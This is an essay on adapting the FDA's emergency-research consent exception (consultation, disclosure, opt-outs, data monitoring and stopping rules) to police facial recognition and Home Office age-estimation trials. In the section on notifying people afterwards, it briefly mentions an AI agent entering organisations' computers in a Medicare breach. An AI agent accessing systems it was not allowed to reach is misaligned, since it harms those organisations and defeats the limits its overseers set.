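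If that is right, a lack of refused trials could be a good sign, because the worst proposals never reach a board. But boards that approve everything would produce the same record. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what researchers planned before the consultation and what they changed afterwards. Feldman and colleagues recommend that the FDA require investigators to document any changes they make in response to the community's concerns. RSI's researchers could have done this easily by keeping a running list.

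Largent and colleagues have a stronger argument in the TiME trial, which tested whether longer dialysis sessions would help people with kidney failure. Some clinics gave new patients sessions of at least 4.25 hours, while others kept their usual sessions, which had averaged about 3.5 hours. The researchers did not ask for consent. Too few patients got the longer sessions, largely because patients did not want to stay longer than others at the same clinic, so the researchers had to stop the trial early. A few conversations with patients could have revealed this reluctance, and the researchers later concluded that more consultation might have led to a better design.

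Some people who are consulted will object to any research without consent, but they cannot veto it. Largent and colleagues reply that hearing their objections is still better than proceeding without asking. This is true, but it will not satisfy someone whom researchers enrol despite such an objection. Consultation can improve a trial and expose a bad one, but it does not let each person choose whether to take part.

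### The community of a railway station

The British Transport Police trial at Victoria station resembles an example in the FDA's guide. For a trial of defibrillators in fixed places such as airports, the agency advises investigators to consider whether the people likely to be enrolled live in those places or frequent them. At Victoria, the community where the trial takes place would include station staff, shop workers and nearby residents. The community from which subjects are drawn would be everyone who walks past the cameras, many of whom live far away. Staff could fairly easily survey regular commuters on the platforms, much as the RSI researchers surveyed people in waiting rooms, but tourists passing through once would be much harder to reach.

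Within this second community, the police should pay most attention to people the system is most likely to flag wrongly. In the Metropolitan Police's 2025 figures, most people who triggered false alerts were black, so a force could hold small-group sessions with black Londoners, including some officers had stopped by mistake. Participants might have useful advice on how officers should approach someone after an alert, or what proof of identity should end a stop. These points would probably not come up in a general survey of commuters.

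Cost is not a good reason to skip consultation and disclosure. On the scale of the RSI trial, they would have cost, per site, roughly a twentieth of what British Transport Police had spent on its trial by late September, though a busy station might need more.

People can also be affected by a system that holds no data about them. In *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, Tennison (2024) considers a police force that uses old crime records to decide where to send patrols. Residents of the neighbourhoods it chooses may face more stops and searches even if none of the records concerns them. British data protection law mainly protects the individuals whom data describes, so these residents could have little say. Tennison recommends that organisations assess the effects of such systems on communities as well as individuals, and consult the people affected, not only those whose data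 they use. For facial recognition at a station, this would include consulting people who avoid the station because of the cameras and so are never scanned.

### Do people on the watchlist count?

People on the watchlist belong to the community under the FDA's definition because they share a characteristic that makes them far more likely to be affected. A police force cannot consult them individually before a test without warning the people it hopes to find. Consulting them might also seem pointless, since wanted people presumably don't want to be caught.

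But the people on these lists have other interests that deserve consideration. Some are missing rather than wanted, and may have fled a violent home. Others may be listed because of an old custody photograph, though they were never convicted. Even someone the police are entitled to arrest has a fair interest in being matched accurately and treated properly. Defence lawyers, charities that work with former prisoners and organisations for missing people could advise on these interests without knowing who is on the list. The force could take their advice on accuracy and treatment seriously and still give no weight to a suspect's wish to escape.

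### Consultation at a border

The community where a study takes place and the community it draws its subjects from overlap least at a border. In the Home Office's planned test of age estimation software, residents of Dover belong to the first community, but they will not suffer if the software mistakes a child for an adult. The young people who might suffer may not yet have left their own countries. In emergency medicine, any resident could be the next person in a road accident, so people who comment on a trial have some reason to think of themselves as possible patients.

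A public meeting in Dover could therefore show strong support for the test without including anyone at risk from it. The Home Office would do better to consult people who had recently gone through an age assessment, along with their guardians and refugee organisations. Young people with an undecided asylum claim might be afraid to criticise the department, so someone independent would have to run the sessions and keep their names confidential. The organisers would also need to share the software's test results so that participants could judge the risk.

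Consulting the right people is not enough if officials can ignore what they say. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients opposed the Smart Check fraud software, and the city tested it on welfare applicants anyway.

### Surveys, city councils and ethics committees

The British government's research into public attitudes to facial recognition included a survey of 3,920 adults and a dialogue with under-represented groups. A random sample of that size can estimate national opinion to within about 1.6 percentage points. But if it mirrored the population of England and Wales, it would include only about 160 black adults, and the margin of error for them would be nearly eight points. The dialogue is therefore important, and it could also reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss. Both exercises can influence ministers who are writing a law, but neither could stop a test. Consultation under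 the emergency rule concerns a particular trial in a particular place, and a review board has to consider the results before deciding whether to allow the trial.

The lessons from the medical surveys also apply here. Someone may support police use of facial recognition to find murderers, dislike being scanned on the way to work, and strongly object to being stopped because of a false match. A fair survey would ask about all three and report the answers separately.

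Some American cities go further than consultation. Ordinances in Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco generally require city agencies to get approval from elected representatives before using new surveillance technology. The police must explain publicly what they want to use and under what rules, and residents can speak at the hearings. A council can impose conditions or stop a test before it begins. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance covered borrowed equipment as well as purchases, so agencies could not avoid the approval requirement by running a free trial like the one in Nice.

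San Francisco later weakened this protection. In March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before they have to submit a policy for approval. The police can therefore run a long field test before the decision, and by then they have trained officers and can point to arrests. Voters were entitled to change the law, but their decision illustrates why the FDA does not accept community consent. A majority can agree to a test whose risks fall mainly on a minority, and commuters and visitors have no vote.

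West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has submitted data projects to an ethics committee since 2019. The committee publishes its minutes and can advise the force to change or drop a project, but the chief constable makes the final decision. The committee is therefore weaker than the review board for an emergency trial, which can stop a test. The committee's members can ask good questions about a system, but they are appointed advisers and cannot stand in for the residents it will affect.

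Police forces could adopt one part of the medical procedure and still make the final decision themselves. A review board that approves an emergency trial despite local opposition has to write down the objections and its reasons for overruling them. If a chief constable had to publish the same kind of record before switching on the cameras, objectors would at least get an answer, and a council or a court could judge whether the reasons were good.

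## Public disclosure, opting out and telling people afterwards

Only people who look for a published record of objections will see it. Researchers who use the emergency exception must also find and inform the patients they enrolled. The rule in the eCFR contains five separate duties to inform people or let them leave.

| Duty | Who benefits | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial | The communities consulted | Object, or opt out where the trial allows it |
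| Publish the results and participants' demographics afterwards | The same communities and other researchers | Check earlier claims and avoid repeating a harmful trial |
| Tell each person enrolled as soon as feasible | The patient, or else a representative or relative | Ask questions and complain |
| Let them leave | The same people | Stop taking part without losing any care |
| Pass on a review board's refusal | The FDA, other boards and the sponsor's investigators | Look for the same fault in their own trial |

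If a patient dies before anyone has reached the family, the investigators must still tell the relatives about the trial where they can.

The FDA's guide recommends telling families in person, or failing that by registered letter or an email with a read receipt, and advises against just referring them to a website. A journal article informs other researchers but not the local community, so the sponsor also needs something like a news report or a public meeting. Results should come out within a year, even if the trial stopped early. Sponsors may not promote an experimental product as safe or effective while they are still testing it.

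### The FDA's docket

Sponsors must send the FDA copies of what they tell the public, and the agency files them in a public docket numbered 95S-0158. Anyone can read the docket at the agency's office, look at it online or file a freedom of information request, but finding anything in it is harder. For their review of community surveys, Feldman and colleagues asked for the docket in person and received 15,958 pages, including 289 documents that the agency had not yet sorted. One of the researchers went through every document looking for surveys.

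The docket is therefore more useful to researchers who have months to work through it than to residents who want to know whether their local hospital is running a trial. Even Jon Merz, a medical ethicist who tried to locate every trial that had used the exception, thought they were "a bit hard to find", according to Relias Media's *Use Caution When Leveraging Exception from Informed Consent Rule*.

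The Gray Sheet's *Emergency research rules should not require disclosure of study data, attorney says* reports that the lawyer Jeffrey Gibbs asked the FDA to delete the public disclosure requirement from its draft rule, because clinical studies had historically been confidential. The FDA kept the requirement, but the later trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, showed that the public could still miss a lot.

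### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a solution of chemically modified human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Ambulances did not routinely carry blood, but they could carry PolyHeme because it suited every blood type and kept for more than a year. In March 2003, the FDA authorised its maker, Northfield Laboratories, to test it under the exception, according to a company statement (Northfield Laboratories, 2006).

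The trial enrolled 714 badly injured patients at 29 trauma centres before it closed in the summer of 2006. Ambulance crews gave 350 of them PolyHeme and the other 364 a salt solution. Once patients in the salt solution group reached hospital, doctors gave them blood if they needed it. Patients in the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme and could receive up to six units in the first 12 hours before doctors gave them blood.

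Three ethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected to the hospital stage in an open letter to review boards. Grassley (2006), who chaired the US Senate's finance committee, sent the letter to the FDA. The ethicists supported the exception to informed consent and did not object to the ambulance stage, because crews had only salt solution, which cannot correct severe blood loss. But hospitals had blood, which works well despite its risks. They argued that if "unsatisfactory" treatment meant any imperfect treatment, the exception would cover too many patients. They wanted hospitals to ask for consent or switch patients to blood as soon as they had a suitable match.

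They also wondered why the hospital stage lasted 12 hours. It was probably meant to imitate the situation of a wounded soldier who could not be evacuated. But the trial's patients were civilians in cities, and half of them reached hospital within 26 minutes. They would then have borne any added risk of going without blood for the benefit of soldiers overseas, which is hard to reconcile with a prospect of direct benefit to the patients themselves.

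Northfield replied that blood might not be the best early treatment, because evidence was growing that transfusions could disturb the immune system and lead to organ failure. PolyHeme, it said, might avoid this. Kipnis and his colleagues thought this was a good reason to run a trial with consent. They also pointed out that the worst-injured patients receive the most blood, so a link between transfusions and deaths is weak evidence that transfusions cause harm.

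Mark Cichon, one of the investigators, gave a different answer, telling American Medical News (2004) that consent might be impossible in hospital too because of the patient's mental state. This was surely true of many patients, but the exception also requires existing treatment to be unproven or unsatisfactory, and a patient's mental state does not affect how well blood transfusions work.

After 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the others. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about one percentage point fewer deaths with PolyHeme to over eight points more, so the trial could not rule out serious harm. Duke Health was therefore too generous in describing the outcomes as similar because the difference was not statistically significant. Organ failure was no less common with PolyHeme. The product missed its target of being no worse than standard care, the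 FDA refused to approve it in May 2009, and Northfield went bankrupt, as *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023) recounts.

Several review boards had noticed the problem with the hospital stage and withheld approval. By November 2004, 16 boards had approved the trial and two had not. By March 2006, Northfield counted 32 approvals. Kipnis and his colleagues could not confirm that anyone had formally reported the objection to the FDA or warned the other boards. They tried to get a list of the boards so they could write to them, but failed.

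The duty to pass on a refusal should prevent this, but it depends on the sponsor, which has the most to lose if other boards hear of the objection. It also applies only when a board formally decides it cannot approve a trial, so a hospital that quietly drops out may leave no record. A public list of refusals, with reasons, would be more reliable.

### What the public did not hear

Northfield had already tested PolyHeme in 152 patients having surgery for a weakened main artery. Burton (2006) revealed in the *Wall Street Journal* that ten of the 81 patients given PolyHeme had heart attacks within a week, and two of them died. None of the 71 patients given real blood had a heart attack. If the treatment had no effect on heart attacks, all ten would have occurred in the PolyHeme group in only about one in 700 trials.

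Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the cause may have been something other than PolyHeme. Northfield's chief executive, Steven Gould, blamed the way doctors had managed patients' fluids, according to Medical Device Daily. He may have been right, but that would still have been worth telling the public before ambulance crews with no experience of the product began giving it to strangers.

The company denied hiding anything. It had given the FDA the full data, the study had led to three publications, and it said it had ended the study early in 2000 because too few patients were enrolling (BioCentury's *Northfield off on WSJ report* (2006)). It released the heart attack figures in March 2006, a month after the newspaper article and about two years after the trauma trial had begun.

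*This is Why Nobody Trusts the Pharmaceutical Industry, Part 2* (Holmes Report, 2006) quotes a *Journal* passage saying that several hospitals had told community meetings that earlier trials showed PolyHeme to be safe, and that their printed materials left out the heart attacks. Northfield said the review boards had received a summary of all its previous studies. If so, the boards knew more than the people whose opinions they were supposed to consider. The docket contains survey answers about this trial from almost 3,000 people, but it is unclear how many of them had heard about the heart attacks.

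The exception requires results to be published only for trials that use it, and the surgical trial apparently did not. But it did require the risks of the trauma trial to be published beforehand, and a risk seen in an earlier trial is an obvious one to include.

Withheld results also harm patients in other companies' trials. In a trial with 75 patients in each group, a product that raised the death rate from 10% to 13% would cause about two extra deaths, too few to tell apart from chance. Researchers would have to combine several trials to detect the increase, and outsiders cannot do that if companies leave half the results unpublished.

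Researchers from the US National Institutes of Health and the advocacy group Public Citizen eventually combined the results of 16 trials of five blood substitutes, with 3,711 patients, in *Cell-free hemoglobin-based blood substitutes and risk of myocardial infarction and death* (2008). There were 164 deaths among patients given a substitute and 123 among the others, an increase in risk of 30% (95% confidence interval 5% to 61%). The risk of a heart attack was 2.7 times as high. The researchers calculated that the danger was already apparent by 2000 from results the FDA held but other scientists could not always see. They wrote that the agency would probably have prevented later deaths and heart attacks if it had halted trials then (Public Citizen's *Study Finds New Blood Substitutes Increase Risk of Death, Heart Attacks* (2008)).

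This analysis mixed surgical, stroke and trauma patients, most of whom were probably never far from a blood bank, so it doesn't show whether a substitute would help someone bleeding to death in a remote place. In the PolyHeme trauma trial, investigators reported heart attacks in 3% of the PolyHeme group and 1% of the other group, but experts who reviewed the records without knowing which treatment each patient had received found no real difference. These uncertainties don't justify keeping the earlier results from the public, because a review board, a rival company or a worried resident could have weighed them in 2003.

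The secrecy also damaged trust in the trial. Residents who had heard at a meeting that PolyHeme was safe could now read about the heart attacks in a newspaper. By 10 March 2006, four of the trial's 31 hospitals had stopped recruiting, at least temporarily.

### The blue bracelets

People who did not want PolyHeme could ask for a light-blue bracelet with the words "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". Only about 50 people in the Richmond area of Virginia opted out, according to VCU News (2006).

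People without an opt-out bracelet had not necessarily agreed to take part. In a letter to the FDA, Grassley complained that the agency's website did not explain how to get a bracelet. People could ask for one at a community meeting, but those run by one Chicago-area hospital drew between zero and five people on average. The trial also covered hospitals in 18 states, and anyone injured while driving through those states could be enrolled. Those who got a bracelet had to wear it constantly for as long as the trial lasted.

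The FDA does not require researchers to offer a way to opt out and leaves that decision to the review board. When researchers offer one, it works only if the ambulance crew has time to notice it. A more recent scheme at Vanderbilt University's medical centre warns people that they might still be enrolled in a trial after asking for an opt-out bracelet, and promises not to use their data if that happens (VUMC's *Opt Out of Trauma Research*). Bracelets are worth having for the few people who know about them, but the number of wearers does not show how many people object.

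### What patients and families remember

The PAMPer team publicised its trial of plasma in air ambulances by radio, newspapers, telephone, flyers, websites and YouTube. Campwala and colleagues later interviewed 93 patients and relatives. None remembered hearing about the trial beforehand, and none knew they could have opted out. The timing cannot have helped, because the publicity took place in 2012 and 2013 and the trial ran from 2014 to 2017. Later trials, such as the RSI sedation trial, have relied more on social media.

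Telling people afterwards did not work much better. Almost half of those interviewed did not recall that they or their relative had been in the trial, although every relative eligible for an interview had signed a form agreeing to continued participation. The interviews took place about three and a half years after the injury, so some people had presumably forgotten.

Campwala and colleagues also tested how much the trial's outcome affected people's views. At first, 88% accepted their own enrolment without consent. This rose to 95% when they heard that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 80% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. Some people were evidently judging the result as well as the decision to enrol them. A survey will therefore make the procedure look more acceptable after a successful trial than after a failed one.

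A recent Dutch survey found similar approval after a trial with a much higher death rate. The INCEPTION trial tested a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs when ordinary resuscitation has failed. Researchers asked patients or relatives for consent afterwards, and Dutch law waived consent if the patient died first. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 32 completed questionnaires, in which 26 respondents (81.3%) approved of the consent procedure and three disapproved. Seven said they had not been aware of the trial, while 25 remembered being told about it and 19 remembered written information.

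Both surveys mostly missed the people with the strongest reasons to object. The PAMPer interviews covered 70 of the 169 patients enrolled in Pittsburgh. Relatives who had refused to sign the consent form were not eligible. Only nine relatives of patients who had died took part, and another seven people declined because the death was too painful to discuss. Only one respondent was black.

The Dutch survey missed most of the families who had never had a chance to consent. Their relatives made up 57 of the 88 patients at the hospitals that took part, but the researchers could contact only eight of these families. All eight replied, and two disapproved, compared with one of the other 24 respondents. If these families had made up the same share of the survey as of the trial, disapproval would have been about 18% instead of 9%. That estimate depends on two people's answers and could easily be wrong,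 but it suggests that the 9% figure is too low.

Several respondents said that grief kept them from taking anything in. One woman recalled that staff told her about the trial just after her husband died, but "it didn't really register". Others valued a later conversation with the doctors. Investigators should tell families about the trial promptly, because the patient may still be able to leave it, and offer to explain it again a few months later.

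### Signs, detours and wanted people

Emergency trials have to be publicised in advance because an unconscious patient cannot read a leaflet. A commuter can read a sign on the spot, but if the sign is next to the camera, the software may already have scanned their face. The sign needs to be far enough from the camera for people to choose another route, and it should point to one, as the floor stickers in Berlin did. British Transport Police publishes the dates and places of its tests in advance. But if years of advertising reached none of the people in the PAMPer survey, a page on a police website will not reach most passengers at Victoria.

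An entrance without cameras is a better way for a station to let people opt out than an equivalent of the bracelet, because nobody has to register. To ignore people who had opted out, the software would have to recognise them, so they would have to give the police a photograph and would still be scanned.

But people must be able to use that entrance without attracting attention. In the London trials, some officers treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious even though they had been briefed that it was not. A police force should therefore record any stop of someone who turned away from the cameras and let evaluators check the reason.

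An unscanned entrance also helps people wanted by the police avoid detection. Emergency researchers don't face this drawback, because publicising a blood transfusion trial doesn't help anyone evade the police. Avoidance also affects the test's results. If wanted people stay away, a publicised test will lead to fewer arrests than a secret one.

For a test, this drawback seems acceptable. The police can still use volunteers to count the faces the system misses, as in Berlin, and can keep looking for wanted people as they did before. If the force later wants to use the cameras without warning people, it can use evidence from the test to argue for that.

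### Telling people they were scanned

Unlike a hospital, which knows whom it has enrolled, the police do not know who most passers-by are. To tell each of them about the scan, the police would have to identify everyone and keep their contact details, which would invade people's privacy far more than deleting the scan at once. A public report therefore has to be enough for the crowd as a whole.

The police can do more for people the system flags. An officer who stops someone could hand over a card explaining that the stop was part of a test, why the system reported a match, and how to complain or ask the force to delete the data. But in the last six London trials, 20 of the 42 people who triggered alerts never spoke to an officer, because officers dismissed the match or lost them in the crowd. If those matches were wrong, the police couldn't tell the people affected because they didn't know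 who they were. The report on a trial should at least say how many such cases there were.

Crowds are a special case because telling people afterwards would require identifying strangers. The Home Office will know the name of every young person whose age it estimates at Dover, so it could tell each of them, and their adviser, what the software estimated and how the officer used it. It also has records of the people whose visa photographs it used to test the algorithms, and could write to them, though this would be inconvenient. Organisations whose computers an AI agent has entered are also identifiable. OpenAI, for example, could have told Services Australia about the Medicare breach as soon as its security team had documented it.

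### What the police could keep secret

The police have good reasons to keep some information secret. Publishing the names on a watchlist could warn suspects or endanger a missing person who has fled a violent home. Revealing which disguises or camera angles defeat the software would help people evade it. Announcing beforehand that a force will look for a particular suspect at a particular station could lead the suspect to stay away.

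But these reasons justify withholding very little of what the public needs to know about a test. A wanted man gains nothing from learning that the software wrongly flags one face in 6,000, or that half of the 2,000 people on the watchlist are wanted for violent offences. It also doesn't help him to know what the force is trying to find out, what result would count as failure, or how many innocent people officers stopped last month. An independent reviewer could examine the sensitive details and publish a judgement without revealing them. EU law allows too much secrecy, since it lets police forces register some AI tests in a section of a database that the public cannot see.

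London's pilot of handheld facial recognition came to light only when a politician questioned the mayor. This secrecy was clearly unnecessary, because knowing that the pilot existed could not have helped any suspect avoid a police officer.

A police force that followed the medical rule would also publish the demographics of the people it had tested the technology on. If it tested a camera on a crowd, it would need to estimate the racial makeup of the passers-by, perhaps by having observers count a sample, and record the race of everyone flagged. Readers could then judge whether false alerts fell disproportionately on one group. The force would have to report disappointing tests as fully as successful ones, and could not advertise the technology as effective while testing it.

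The Home Office has the same choice to make before it tries age estimation on asylum seekers in 2027. So far, the public knows about its test results mainly through a leak. Unlike a camera's location, these results would be of little help to anyone trying to deceive the system, because knowing an error rate does not change how old a person looks. Refugee organisations and lawyers could use them to challenge the trial's design before an officer relies on a wrong estimate.

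## Independent data monitoring and stopping rules

The emergency exception also requires a data monitoring committee to check results as they accumulate, because results published after a trial come too late to protect its participants. FDA regulations require such a committee only for trials under this exception, according to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), although sponsors of other large trials often choose to have one.

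### Who sits on the committee and what they see

A data monitoring committee usually has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, according to SISCER's *Lecture 4*, course notes from a statistics institute at the University of Washington. The sponsor generally appoints and pays them, but they should have no other continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment.

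The sponsor and the committee agree in advance what data the members will see, how often they will meet and what would lead them to recommend stopping. Meetings often have two parts. In the open part, the sponsor and investigators can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the closed part, the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis look at how patients in each group are doing.

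Investigators don't see this comparison because it could change how they run the trial. A doctor who heard that the treated patients were doing slightly better might become reluctant to enrol patients who might get the placebo, before anyone knew whether the difference was real. The FDA recommends that committee members know which group is getting the new treatment, because they could not properly weigh its risks against its benefits if they saw only "Group A" and "Group B".

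The committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to follow them. According to SISCER, sponsors almost always do. A sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would take a considerable risk, since it must also keep the FDA and the review boards informed of serious safety problems.

A review board also oversees the trial while it is running, but it generally sees only the results for both groups combined, as the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. (This update of the FDA's 2006 guide was still a draft in July 2026.) If 20 of 100 patients have died, the board cannot tell whether ten died in each group or 16 in one and four in the other. Auditors check that hospitals followed the plan and kept accurate records, but they do not compare the treatments. The regulator can halt a trial but relies heavily on what the sponsor reports.

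### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Even if a treatment does nothing, the patients who get it will do slightly better or worse than the others by chance, and the gap will change as results come in. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the treatment does nothing, a committee that applies this test once, at the end, has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. If it applies the same test five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to 14.2%. With 20 tests it is 24.8%, and with unlimited tests the committee would be certain to find a significant difference eventually.

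A trial with several looks at the data should require stronger evidence at each look than a trial with one. Statisticians measure the strength of the evidence with a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, roughly the difference expected from chance. In a trial with a single look, a z-score of 1.96 is enough. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed boundaries, or minimum z-scores for each look, that start very high and fall as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary is 4.56 divided by the square root of the look's number.

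| Look | Share of data collected | z-score needed to stop | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

Over all five looks, the chance of a false alarm is back to 5%. In a trial of 1,000 patients with a death rate of about 30%, the two groups' death rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to stop the trial at the first look, but by only about six at the last. The committee can therefore stop early if the difference is very large, and the final test is hardly stricter than it would be without the earlier looks.

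Another statistician, Pocock, had proposed using the same boundary at every look, which is 2.41 for a trial with five looks. This makes it easier to stop early, but the final test is so strict that the trial needs more patients. Pocock later recommended against his own method.

The stopping boundaries are guidelines, and the committee can depart from them. If a treatment crosses the boundary for benefit just as a safety problem appears, members could reasonably want more data before stopping the trial. Stopping for benefit before the boundary is crossed is riskier, because the false alarm rate is no longer under control and the results may be hard to interpret.

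### Stopping for harm

The FDA says that stopping a trial for harm should usually require less proof than stopping it for benefit. A committee that wrongly stops a trial for harm may deprive patients of a useful treatment. But if it waits for near certainty, more people will receive a product that already appears to be killing patients. Waiting is especially hard to justify when those people never agreed to take the risk.

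The first trial under the emergency exception showed why this matters. The FDA approved it on 21 November 1996, seven weeks after issuing the rule. The sponsor, Baxter Healthcare, was testing diaspirin cross-linked haemoglobin, a blood substitute similar to PolyHeme. Alongside standard care, doctors at 17 trauma centres gave patients in severe shock from blood loss half a litre of either the product or a salt solution. Those who remained critically ill could get up to half a litre more.

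*Monitoring a clinical trial conducted under the food and drug administration regulations* (Lewis, Berry and colleagues, 2001) recounts how the committee acted before the first planned analysis. A review of deaths had found an imbalance between the two groups, and 24 days later the committee recommended suspending enrolment. Further data confirmed the excess deaths but did not explain them, and the trial ended with 112 of its planned 850 patients.

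*Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb) in the treatment of severe traumatic hemorrhagic shock* (1999) reports that 24 of the 52 patients who received the product (46%) had died by 28 days, compared with eight of the 46 who received the salt solution (17%). These figures exclude 14 patients who received neither fluid. The overall rate of adverse events did not differ between the groups, so a committee that looked only at that rate could have missed the danger.

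The difference in deaths corresponds to a z-score of about 3. Under the five-look boundaries in the table, an equally large benefit would not have been enough to stop the trial at the first look, after 170 patients. A committee that required equally strong evidence of harm would have had to let the trial continue. If the difference had stayed the same through all 850 patients, the treated group would have had about 120 more deaths than the other group. The true figure would probably have been lower, because trials that stop early on an extreme result tend to exaggerate the effect.

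Lewis, Berry and colleagues concluded that the monitoring had worked well. If the product was to blame, the monitoring clearly prevented deaths. But at its average pace, the trial would have enrolled seven or eight more patients during the 24 days between the discovery and the recommendation. The committee could have suspended enrolment first and checked the data afterwards, since a pause is easy to reverse.

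A monitoring board sometimes has good reason to continue a trial despite unfavorable results. The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy, which many doctors already prescribed after menopause, in more than 27,000 women. According to SISCER, by May 2001 its monitoring board was convinced that the therapy would not protect women from heart disease. The board let the trials continue because only unequivocal results would change what doctors did. The trial of combined hormones stopped in July 2002, three years early, because women taking them had more heart disease and invasive breast cancer. The evidence did change medical practice, but those women had volunteered. Continuing a trial to persuade doctors would be much harder to justify if the participants had not consented.

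### Stopping for futility

A committee can also stop a trial that is very unlikely to answer its question. The Established Status Epilepticus Treatment Trial (ESETT) compared three drugs for seizures that continue after the usual first treatment. *Randomized Trial of Three Anticonvulsant Medications for Status Epilepticus* (Kapur, Elm and colleagues, 2019) reports that 57 emergency departments enrolled adults and children under the exception. The researchers planned up to 795 enrolments, with interim analyses after 400, 500, 600 and 700.

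The trial would stop if, at any analysis, the calculated probability that the full trial would identify a best or a worst drug was below 5%. After 400 enrolments the probability was 1%, and enrolment ended in November 2017 on the monitoring board's recommendation. The three drugs had worked in 47%, 45% and 46% of patients. Stopping early avoided up to 395 further enrolments, and doctors learned that they could expect about the same success with any of the three.

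However, the hospitals kept enrolling children because the researchers could not rule out that the drugs' effects differed by age. This was defensible, since doctors had to treat these children anyway and all three drugs were already in common use. But the trial had ended for adults, and a parent could fairly ask why researchers still needed to enrol children without permission for a secondary analysis.

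### A monitoring plan for facial recognition

Yeung and Li argue that anyone running a field test should state in advance its purpose, what data will count as evidence and what result would count as success. A monitoring plan would also specify which results should stop the test.

The cause of harm is easier to identify in a facial recognition trial than in many medical trials. If a diabetic patient has a heart attack, the committee cannot tell from that case alone whether a new diabetes drug caused it, so it has to compare the number of heart attacks in each group. If officers stop the wrong person after an alert, the record shows why they did it, so one serious case can be enough to pause the trial.

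| What the committee counts | When the trial pauses |
|---|---|
| False alerts | The running total reaches a limit set in advance |
| Stops of the wrong person | At least 14 of the first 20 people stopped are the wrong person |
| Force or detention after a false alert | A single case |
| False alerts by race, sex and age | A group's share of false alerts is far above its share of the crowd |

The limits for false alerts can be worked out much like the medical boundaries. Suppose a police force promises no more than one false alert per 6,000 faces, roughly what the National Physical Laboratory found for the Metropolitan Police's software, and plans to scan 60,000 people. The committee could check the running total after every 12,000 faces and pause the trial if it reached 6, 9, 12, 15 or 17 at those five checks, respectively. At the promised rate, it would expect totals of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

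If the software performed as promised, the chance of a needless pause at any point would be at most about 10%. That is looser than the usual 5%, but a short pause would be only a small burden on the force. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the trial would probably pause at the first check, and the chance of a pause by the second would be at least 84%.

The limit for wrong stops is more lenient. If officers were right about half of the people they stopped, the trial would have a 6% chance of a needless pause. But if they were right about only 30%, it would have about a 40% chance of getting past its first 20 stops without a pause. A force that wanted more protection could set a lower limit and accept more needless pauses.

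The committee would need a statistician, someone who understands the software, a lawyer who knows discrimination law and an experienced officer from another force. None should have financial ties to the software company or its rivals. Someone whom officers had stopped by mistake would have valuable experience, but might have a legal claim against the force. If so, that person could advise the committee without voting. A committed campaigner or a police chief who had publicly promoted the technology could also advise without voting.

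Small forces might struggle to find these people. The FDA clarified in its 2013 guide for review boards that sponsors may use an existing committee instead of setting up their own. British forces could likewise share one. A shared committee would also see more data, and might notice a software fault before any single force had enough cases to suspect one.

Unlike investigators in a blinded drug trial, officers cannot avoid knowing some of the results, because they make the arrests. But the force could avoid announcing arrest totals halfway through, since publicity would make it harder to admit later that the test had failed. The committee would be most useful for examining errors that the force might overlook or prefer to explain away.

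A committee that could only make recommendations would probably be too weak for a police trial, because no regulator has to approve the results afterwards. The officer in charge should be able to pause a test on the spot, and the test should pause automatically if it reaches a limit. Only the committee should be able to restart it. The independent body proposed by the British government could appoint the committee's members and hear appeals from the force.

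### How many faces a trial needs

Some of the most important comparisons need far more data than police trials have collected. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 people in one group and one in 2,000 in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a force would have to scan about 47,000 people from each group. It would then expect about 47 false alerts in the first group and 24 in the second.

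The ten early London trials scanned about 18,260 faces. Even if these had been split evenly between the two groups, the Metropolitan Police would have expected only about nine false alerts in one group and five in the other, and would have had less than a one in four chance of detecting the difference. Crowds are rarely split so evenly, and if the group with the higher error rate made up a tenth of the crowd, the police would need to scan roughly 230,000 people to detect the difference reliably.

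Better software makes the comparison even harder. If the two rates were one in 250,000 and one in 500,000, the force would need almost 12 million faces from each group to compare them. A difference that small would matter much less to any one passer-by, so a committee might reasonably decide to look at what happens after an alert instead.

A committee cannot always wait for statistical proof, and a few cases can sometimes be informative. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 figures were black. If half of the people who passed the cameras were black, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in 18. If a fifth were black, it would do so about one time in 13,000. The committee would therefore need to know the crowd's makeup. It would also need to see the watchlist, because a list with many black faces could produce more false alerts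 for black passers-by even if the software recognised everyone equally well.

Small numbers also make it hard to judge how often officers approached the right person. Yeung and Li report ten correct matches among 27 approaches in the early London trials, which is 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 56%. The uncertainty is larger than this interval because conditions changed between trials.

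### When a police trial should give up

Arrests can also be too rare to justify continuing a trial. According to SISCER, a trial of blood thinners for people with Covid-19 who were not in hospital ended early because only three of 558 participants had a blood clot. The drugs could hardly have prevented enough clots to be worth taking.

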